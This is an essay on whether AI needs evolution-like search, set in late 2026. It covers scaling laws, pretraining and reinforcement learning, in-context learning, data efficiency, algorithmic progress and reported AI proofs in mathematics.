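With squared error, averaged gradients provide the same kind of information that evolution uses, namely correlations with the target. If a network's output is p, the target is f, and the error is the average of ½(p − f)², the gradient is the average of p∇p minus the average of f∇p. Only the second term depends on f, and it contains one correlation with f for each parameter. Gradient descent can therefore use billions of correlations at a time, many more than natural selection can.

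This counts against the idea that evolution can find structures that training can't. But it doesn't show that present methods will find what evolution found. The theorem guarantees only that some learning algorithm exists, and that algorithm need not be gradient descent on a transformer. The learner also needs the same information about fitness that the environment gave evolution, which could take vast resources to reproduce. And the amount of resources this theory counts as reasonable can still be far more than anyone has.

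The theorem also covers only what evolution does reliably, not what it might do once by luck. If 10^40 creatures have ever lived, the top of Baum's range, and each had been a fresh guess at the same missing structure, they would probably have found at most about 133 bits at once. For the human line, with at most ten million individuals in each of the 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, the limit is about 41 bits. Real mutations are far less efficient than fresh guesses, so the largest leaps were probably much smaller. A larger leap would have required extreme luck, which only a selection effect could hide.

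### The claimed proof that human-level AI is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning human behaviour concerns a similar cliff. Their imaginary engineer looks for a program that chooses suitable behaviours slightly more often than random choice would. If b of the B possible behaviours would be suitable in a situation, a random choice is suitable with probability b/B. Her method only has to find such a program some of the time. According to the theorem, even this is intractable, because a method that managed it could also solve a problem known to be hard.

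Guerzhoy traces the gap in the proof to a symbol with two meanings. In the discussion it means the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it means any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof is valid if the engineer's method must work on all such data, but then it shows only that some computable functions are too hard to learn from examples, which Valiant had established in 1984.

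Guerzhoy considers a possible repair. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble information so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output. If human behaviour includes the results of such calculations, part of it is unlearnable. But people have limited working memory and usually do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, the learner sees the intermediate steps, which may make the problem much easier. Without those steps, the task may become impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, no one could predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but producing such messages doesn't seem to be an important part of human intelligence. People may also use only algorithms that already exist as computer code, which a learner could then find in its training data.

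Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that their theorem gives a reliable lower limit on the difficulty of real engineers' task, because real engineers lack the ideal conditions that the imaginary engineer in the proof has. Guerzhoy replies that the proof makes the imaginary engineer's task easier in some ways but may make it harder in others, since she has to cope with arbitrary data. To establish a lower limit, the proof would have to show that human behaviour itself contains a large puzzle with no usable intermediate steps, and it doesn't address that.

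## Does learning from human data replace evolution's search?

Evolution and human culture have already done an enormous amount of search, and people have written down many of the results. A network trained to predict that text could learn those results without repeating the search. Human writing also contains many of the intermediate steps that keep training from becoming blind search.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wrote in October 2025 that "we are not going to re-run evolution," in an essay reposted by MarketNews. He argued that a network with billions of parameters needs a training signal that carries a lot of information, and that internet documents provide one. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning the version of evolution that people can run. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said pretraining is meant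 to provide a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

One of his early projects at OpenAI trained an agent, without pretraining, to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, rewarding it when it completed a task. Random typing and clicking almost never completes a task, so the agent got hardly any rewards to learn from. Developers now train similar agents successfully by starting with a pretrained language model. In Raj's formula, pretraining lowers R, the number of things that must go right together before the score improves.

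Patel objected that the genome is far too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must mostly have found a way of learning, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a network both picks up knowledge and develops general methods for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge gets in the way, because models rely on it and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

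### How predicting text produces a way of learning

A network trained only to predict can acquire the ability to learn. Suppose the training data consist of millions of short lists of number pairs, each following a different straight line. One list is "1 → 5, 2 → 7, 4 → ?". Memorising this line won't help with the next list. To keep reducing its error, the network has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs (double the number and add 3) and apply it to get 11. Once gradient descent has adjusted the parameters so that the network does this, it can learn new lines from the examples in its input while the parameters stay fixed.

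Researchers call a network's ability to learn from its prompt in-context learning. Gradient descent is the outer loop, and the inner loop is a learning procedure that nobody designed. This kind of learning is useful all the time in predicting ordinary text. A character in a novel may have an odd way of speaking, or a term may be defined on page 2 of a manual and used on page 30, and a network that learns from the earlier passage predicts the later one better.

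Karpathy said that researchers studying the straight-line task found signs of something like gradient descent inside the trained network. They also set a network's weights by hand so that it carried out gradient descent as it read. He thinks language models may do something similar, but says nobody really knows.

Ordinary training produced a learning procedure as a by-product, and a learning procedure is the kind of structure that evolution was supposedly needed to find. This counts against the signal claim, the part of the strong search thesis which says that directed methods get no indication of where the needed structure lies. How well the procedure learns is a separate question. When Cotra looked at GPT-3, a language model from 2020, its prompt learning seemed limited to tasks that a person could do from the description alone in under a minute.

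### What the data might leave out

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) argues that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data". A model can combine these concepts and draw conclusions from them, but it can't reshape them to fit a new situation as people do. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes working out an idea independently from copying it. Children mostly form the concept of a chair on their own and attach the word to it later. On this view, text contains the products of thinking but very little of the process that creates concepts. Evolution found that process through a much richer search, which varied many features of the brain at once and selected them by how well a mind grew from them.

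He also warns against judging models by what they can say. If a person says sensible things about an area of mathematics, we can infer that they will recognise the same structures elsewhere, but that inference fails for a system trained on millions of such statements. Similarly, a search engine can return a superb poem in seconds without being able to write poetry.

A fair test is hard to find. In 2023, TsviBT suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could learn to use the idea from a few examples. Nick Tarleton, another commenter, later said he would expect a near-future model to notice the relevant quantity by itself if it saw several problems involving it. TsviBT then agreed that this wouldn't be very surprising and called the original example confused. Important concepts develop over centuries and overlap with many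 others, so it is unclear what to remove. Another commenter, Raemon, went further and argued that creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, which smart people do faster and with better building blocks.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in an interview with Patel shortly before Karpathy's. He argued that predicting what people would say gives a system no goal in the world and no way to learn from the results of its actions. Animals learn from those results without needing labeled examples. Karpathy gave much the same answer as Zador, that evolution has already built many abilities into animals before they start learning. Sutton's objection applies less to current systems than to pretraining alone, because developers now add a stage in which models try tasks and get rewards. But people still choose the rewards, and a model's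 parameters normally stop changing once it is released.

Cotra had a more quantitative worry. She thought a single transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent is nowhere near that efficient, so training would have to produce a better learning procedure inside the model, as it does in the straight-line example. The trouble is that it can take a long time to find out which of two similar models is the better learner. Evolution compared animals over whole generations, which lasted months or years. Cotra's formula for the computation needed is

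training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Cotra estimated training computation as F × H × K × P^α. F is the computation the model does per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of trials it needs. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience each trial takes to give useful feedback. For a model that learns new video games as fast as people do, she assumed F = 10^11, H = 3,600, P = three billion, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her written formula has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but the total is right for three billion.) If each trial took a year, the same model would need about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. She considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible, which is the main reason her central estimates range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

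She also listed ways around the problem. A model could imitate people who already know which actions work in the long run, so it would not have to wait for the results of its own actions. It could also learn short steps of reasoning, chain them together to reach a good answer, and then train on the result. Developers have since relied heavily on both methods.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

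If pretraining supplies most of what a model can do, its abilities might stop at what people have written. Demski describes how later training raises this limit. With training on human ratings, the limit becomes people's ability to recognise a good answer, which is often better than their ability to produce one. Training on problems that a computer can mark does not need human judgement. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and training reinforces those that reach a correct answer.

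Researchers disagree about whether this last method teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Each model got k attempts at a problem, and one correct attempt was enough. A model with a chance p of succeeding on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving the problem, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 92% chance in 256 attempts.

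The models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models generally solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and had made some other useful reasoning rarer. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new kinds of reasoning.

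One of the two main replies came from Wen and colleagues, who pointed out that more attempts give a model more chances to guess the right answer. In one popular test every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers reached by sound reasoning, the original models lost their advantage. However, Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand, and guessing can't explain their programming results so easily.

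The other reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest, and on some mathematics tasks where it was already strong, the result looked more like Yue's.

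Gan and Isola improved large pretrained models by random guessing, which fits the idea that pretraining builds most of a model's skills. Their result would be very hard to explain if later training had to build each skill from scratch.

But on long tasks, a more reliable old ability can be hard to distinguish from a new one. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 10^-46. If training raises the success rate to 99.9% per step, the chance becomes 37%. The trained model can now complete a proof that the original almost never would, even though the original could already do each step. Yue's result is therefore compatible with very large gains from reinforcement learning, if difficult work breaks down into steps a pretrained model sometimes gets right.

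### Three tests and the mathematics of 2026

In early 2025, TsviBT named three things that AI systems would not be able to do soon, but that general AI could do:

- come up with many mathematical concepts about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- perform as well as the language models of the time with 300 times less training data

Since then, AI has improved most at mathematics. In the 2025 dialogue, Demski complained that a language model asked to prove a new theorem would typically produce a plausible proof with a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the errors harder to find. By the end of 2026, AI had proved several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and disproved others, and a computer had checked many of the proofs line by line in a language called Lean.

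Some of these results are new combinations of old ideas. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the tools were familiar but their use on this problem seemed new. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said AI can try all the known methods and persist longer in difficult territory without being overwhelmed.

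In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that any proof would. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The experts had underestimated how far existing concepts could go, which supports Raemon's view of creativity more than TsviBT's.

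Combining known ideas can still require an enormous search. If a proof uses five of a thousand known techniques in the right order, there are about 10^15 possible sequences. A model that can narrow each choice to ten leaves only 100,000. In such a case, search is still necessary, but human data supply the techniques and enough experience of using them to make it feasible.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to describe as already in the data. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the goal is to set n on/off switches so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with n. Zhang (2026) explains in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, a Chinese news report, that most experts believed the hypothesis and hundreds of papers relied on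 it. A system that only repeated its sources would therefore have said the hypothesis was probably true, but OpenAI's model found a disproof on 16 October.

That result doesn't speed up evolution's kind of search, because the faster method needs a written list of the conditions, while selection has only a score for each whole candidate.

The best candidate for a new concept is an auxiliary differential equation, which Zhang reports is new and is the basis for the proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. A model produced the proof on 18 October, and it also settled two other central conjectures in every dimension. Inventing an object to solve a problem is much closer to what TsviBT had in mind than combining known theorems. Whether the equation matters as a concept depends on whether mathematicians find other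 uses for it, and one example is well short of "many".

In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. The proof covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, puts its length at 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Innovation Insights (2026) reported that the proof passed independent verification. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on a very early look it seems to draw on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

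So the most famous result of the year is, for now, poor evidence either way on the first test. Its 17 million lines could contain several important new concepts or none. Checking a proof confirms that it follows from the axioms but doesn't reveal which parts would be useful elsewhere. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?", which a good concept usually does.

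In the same month, a proof appeared that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Its strategy is clear, and Tao says it follows one of the routes experts expected to work. The program first constructs an approximate solution numerically, and then a rigorous argument turns it into an exact one. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that an earlier result in this series, on related equations with an outside force, built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

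On the second test, AI has now done most of the difficult reasoning in plenty of insightful mathematical work. It did so "on its own" to varying degrees. People had posed all of these problems, and mathematicians worked alongside the AI on the fluid equations and the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing which questions are worth asking is a large part of science, and solving famous problems doesn't test that skill. These results are also weak evidence about laboratory science, where an experiment can take months and a computer can't check whether the conclusion is right.

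The first two tests have been partly met, much sooner than one would expect from TsviBT's forecasts. His main argument about data is also somewhat weaker now. He took models' slow learning mainly as a sign that they lacked the methods people use both to learn quickly and to create new ideas, though he accepted that it might be just an inefficiency that more data and computation could make up for. He added that his interpretation would be silly if models were producing many new and useful insights while still learning inefficiently. Models are now close to doing that in mathematics.

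### How much data, and what models remember

The third test looks much further from being met. Patel says Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Cotra estimated that a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, so reading Llama 3's would take about 150,000 years. To pass the test, a model would have to match the systems of early 2025 after training on a 300th of Llama 3's data. That is 50 billion tokens, a sixth of what GPT-3 had. A person would still need about 500 years to read them, so even a model that passed would need far more text than any person does.

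| Learner | Experience used | Equivalent in human time |
|---|---|---|
| Professional video game player | Practice at one game | A few years |
| OpenAI Five, playing Dota | Simulated games | 7,000 years |
| AlphaStar, playing StarCraft | Simulated games | 400,000 years |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | 3,000 years of reading |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 years of reading |
| A model that would pass the third test | 50 billion tokens | 500 years of reading |

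Demski thinks the gap can close. He points to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. By changing the architecture and training on the same text many times, entrants roughly matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text, very roughly 70 times the BabyLM limit of 100 million words. The result is impressive, but GPT-2 was a weak model, and the same methods may reduce the data needed by a smaller factor for more capable models.

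In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues examined more systematically how much data developers could save with unlimited computation. By repeating the data, controlling overfitting and combining several large models, they matched a standard method with about one-fifth of the data. Their experiments used only 200 million tokens, though they predicted that the saving would persist with more. A fivefold saving is useful to companies that are running short of text, but it is much smaller than a 300-fold one.

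Training a small model on a larger model's outputs can also look like an improvement in data efficiency. TsviBT wouldn't count this as one, because the larger model has already done the learning. He compares it to copying the larger model's parameters and claiming to have trained on no data.

The gap in learning efficiency matters more in some fields than in others. Mathematics has a huge literature, and new work is easy to check, so a slow learner can make up for its inefficiency with practice. That is more difficult where there are few examples and new ones are hard to get, as in a new kind of experiment or a job that depends on one company's unwritten habits. If general AI has to work well in such cases, whatever lets people learn from a handful of examples could still be the missing structure.

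Learning from the prompt is the closest thing models have to this kind of fast learning, but a model loses what it picked up once the prompt is gone, unless someone saves the information and supplies it again. In October 2025, Karpathy gave this lack of continual learning as one reason AI agents couldn't yet replace employees.

Patel offered a calculation to explain why models seem so much cleverer about what is in the prompt than about what was in their training data. Llama 3 70B has room in its parameters for about 0.07 bits per token of training data. For each token in the prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, which is 35 million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference in what the model learns. Llama 3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so each one can carry at most 17 bits of new information, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes is that same information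 processed into a form the model can use quickly. Measured in bits of new information, the ratio is closer to 230.

Those working notes also take up too much space to serve as a long-term memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a prompt of a million tokens takes 320 gigabytes, and a year of non-stop reading at Cotra's rate would take about 32,000 gigabytes. Newer designs need less space per token. Many products also have the model write short notes to itself and read them back later, which takes almost no space but keeps only what the model wrote down. Human brains instead change a little with each experience, without having to relearn everything else. Pretraining on human text has not yet supplied a way to do this, as evolution did.

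## How much AI progress has come from scale, and how much from new designs?

Many people who expect scaling to produce general AI accept that models learn less efficiently than humans. They doubt this matters much, because more computation has repeatedly fixed weaknesses that seemed to need a new idea.

### The case for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which can use more and more computation have beaten methods built on human expertise by a large margin, mainly because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by building in knowledge of the problem. This works for a while, but far more computation soon becomes available and the general methods win. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous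 numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of chess.

Sutton's essay named two methods that scale with computation, search and learning, so it supports computationally feasible search as much as bigger networks. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, which is consistent with his objections to language models.

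The blogger Gwern Branwen made the case for scaling up neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier network, and that the diminishing returns many people had expected didn't arrive. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. This still assumes that somebody finds such an architecture first.

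Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that he still believes it. He thinks clever techniques matter little and only about seven things matter much: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep driving improvement, and two conditions that keep the numbers inside the network stable.

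Amodei used two early OpenAI models to illustrate the value of broad training data. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web. When Amodei gave such a model a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression it hadn't been taught. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers extend it from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

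He called it a genuine puzzle that models need trillions of words and people don't, but guessed that the difference probably doesn't matter. His tentative explanation, much like Zador's, is that pretraining falls between evolution and learning within a lifetime. If he is right, pretraining does part of what evolution did, with about fifteen orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor.

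### What a scaling law predicts

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the scaling view its best-known formula, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the error roughly follows

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra error from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra error from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

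The loss on the left is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. The model receives the start of a sentence and gives a probability to each token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

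DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) gives a formula that predicts a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. A model that gave the correct next token a 14% chance every time would score about the same. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need 100 times the computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for that model, equivalent to a 16% chance. With unlimited parameters and data, the predicted loss would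 be 1.69, equivalent to 18%.

The formula also showed that earlier scaling advice wasted computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published scaling laws that recommended putting most additional computation into larger models and relatively little into more data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. It used nearly as much computation as Chinchilla, yet the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would reach only 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

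The published constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Their corrected constants raise E to 1.82 and put Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97. That leaves only 0.16 for further scaling to remove, compared with 0.25 under the original constants. The corrected constants still support the practical advice to increase parameters and data at about the same rate.

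All these constants describe one type of network trained on one mixture of text. A better architecture or better data can change them, so a scaling law predicts only what more computation will achieve with a given design.

### Why prediction error doesn't measure ability

A scaling law for loss also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Suppose a model learns a skill that affects one token in 10,000, such as the result of a difficult calculation, and the probability it assigns to the correct token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. Almost nobody would notice that on a chart, even though the model has learned the skill.

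Raschka points out that lower loss has gone along with better performance surprisingly well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on held-out code from the company's own codebase. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with a similar curve for Claude. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

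That omission is large. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) report several cases in which loss and ability did not change together. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
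|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly equal | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 better | 137 and 149 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, and the capability tests used different settings, so small differences mean little. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain by test settings, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

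Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own curve shows little change in pretraining loss in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. This is strong evidence that larger pretraining runs don't explain all of the progress.

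Then pretraining sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rose by 2% a year in relative terms, then by 17% a year. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability didn't accelerate to match. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

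The chart plots loss against date, so it can't show whether the recent improvement came from computation or from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would make the two much easier to tell apart. He thinks some of the gains may come from fairly boring work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

### Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

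Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning scales much as pretraining does. Other companies had reported that scores on maths contests were log-linear in the length of training, and Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. Log-linear means each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If the first increase takes a model from 40% to 50%, the next takes it to about 60%.

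No score can rise beyond 100%, so the line has to flatten eventually. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves instead, using experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. From the early part of a run, they could predict the results of training for up to 100,000 chip-hours. Many of the design choices they tested only changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. This limits the big-blob view, because more computation can't make up for a training method whose ceiling is too low.

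Developers can also use computation when a model answers a question, by letting it write out more reasoning first. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a model on 1,000 worked examples and then added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning. This raised its score on a maths contest from 50% to 57% without further training.

By late 2026 models were using this method on a much larger scale. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got the highest score, taking an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). It wrote 275 million tokens across the tests, almost four times the median for competing models.

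It is hard to say whether the gains from training language models with reinforcement learning and letting them compute for longer before answering came from scale or from a new design. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Deep Blue won at chess by using a lot of computation on each move. But making these methods work for language models required a strong pretrained model, problems with checkable answers, and a training method that stayed stable over long runs. Researchers had to find that combination before extra computation could help much.

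### How to measure algorithmic progress

The usual way to separate the two sources is to ask how much computation a better method saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* starts from a curve that relates training compute to capability. A better architecture or better-filtered data shifts the curve, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

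In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 method would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the 2026 method is a little over three times as efficient.

The measured gain can depend on how much compute the company uses for the comparison. Suppose it trains a smaller model with the 2026 method and only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 method would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The gain is then only 2.5-fold. Some improvements help more as training runs grow, and a few harm small models. Davidson gives the example of a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only part of the network for each token. It might save 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25.

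Comparing many models also requires a common scale of ability. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by giving each model an ability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, so that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale if results from enough other models link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, between the threefold and the 16- to 60-fold estimates that MIRI discussed.

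Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also grows sixfold a year, the combined effect equals a 30-fold yearly increase in compute with an unchanged method. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 53% of that increase comes from better methods and 47% from more compute. This split is a useful rough guide, but it assumes that the two contributions are independent, and some of the best evidence suggests they aren't.

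### A few large changes or many small ones

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines the sources of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold in total. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten, so the gains they could identify at small scale came to less than 100-fold.

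Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Most leading language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can directly access every earlier token in its input. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network with different amounts of compute and found the transformer about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. By extrapolation, it was about 91 times as efficient at the amount of compute its inventors used in 2017.

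If that growth continued to 10^26 FLOP, the advantage would be nearly 30,000-fold. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is unreliable, but it shows why credit is hard to divide between scale and design. In small experiments, the transformer was just a good improvement. It became enormously valuable once developers built much larger models, which were worth building because they used the transformer.

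The other large change was Chinchilla's correction to the balance between parameters and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the earlier balance as the one serious mistake in transformer settings, which developers had otherwise kept close to the best available. When Gundlach and colleagues included changes that depend on scale, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

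A reply to that analysis, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that smaller improvements have added up to much more than the analysis suggests. Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into parameter changes, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. The reply also finds that on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer training recipes are worth more than ten times as much compute, even without using a larger model's outputs. Modest gains can multiply into a large one, since six separate doublings would give a 64-fold gain.

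Both accounts could be largely right. The period Gundlach studied ended in 2023, and two changes could have produced most of the progress up to then, while many smaller ones produced most of the progress since. A single benchmark can also exaggerate progress if developers improve their training data for the kind of question it contains.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish agreed, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. The main evidence is that most Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 FLOP, and some of these advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on backslashN's post, points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. If they did, computation contributed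 more to the best results than the announcement might suggest.

Kaplan also thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to try out ideas, and an idea that helps mainly at large scale can look ordinary or even harmful in a small test. Blind search has the same problem, since it could throw away a design as important as the transformer if it tested every candidate in a tiny model. Testing every candidate at full size would take vastly more compute.

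### What the important designs cost to find

The history of these designs suggests that progress depends on invention as well as computation. If developers had kept using the LSTM, or kept training huge models on too little text, they would have got much less from the same chips. Sutton's lesson is still a good guide to which designs succeed, since the transformer assumes little about language and makes unusually good use of parallel computation.

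The same history is stronger evidence against the strong search thesis. Earlier translation systems had combined recurrent networks with attention, a mechanism for using information from other tokens. The transformer's inventors removed the recurrent part so that training could run in parallel, rather than trying random architectures. Training the larger of their two main models took eight chips three and a half days, or about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A thousand experiments of that size would have taken 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

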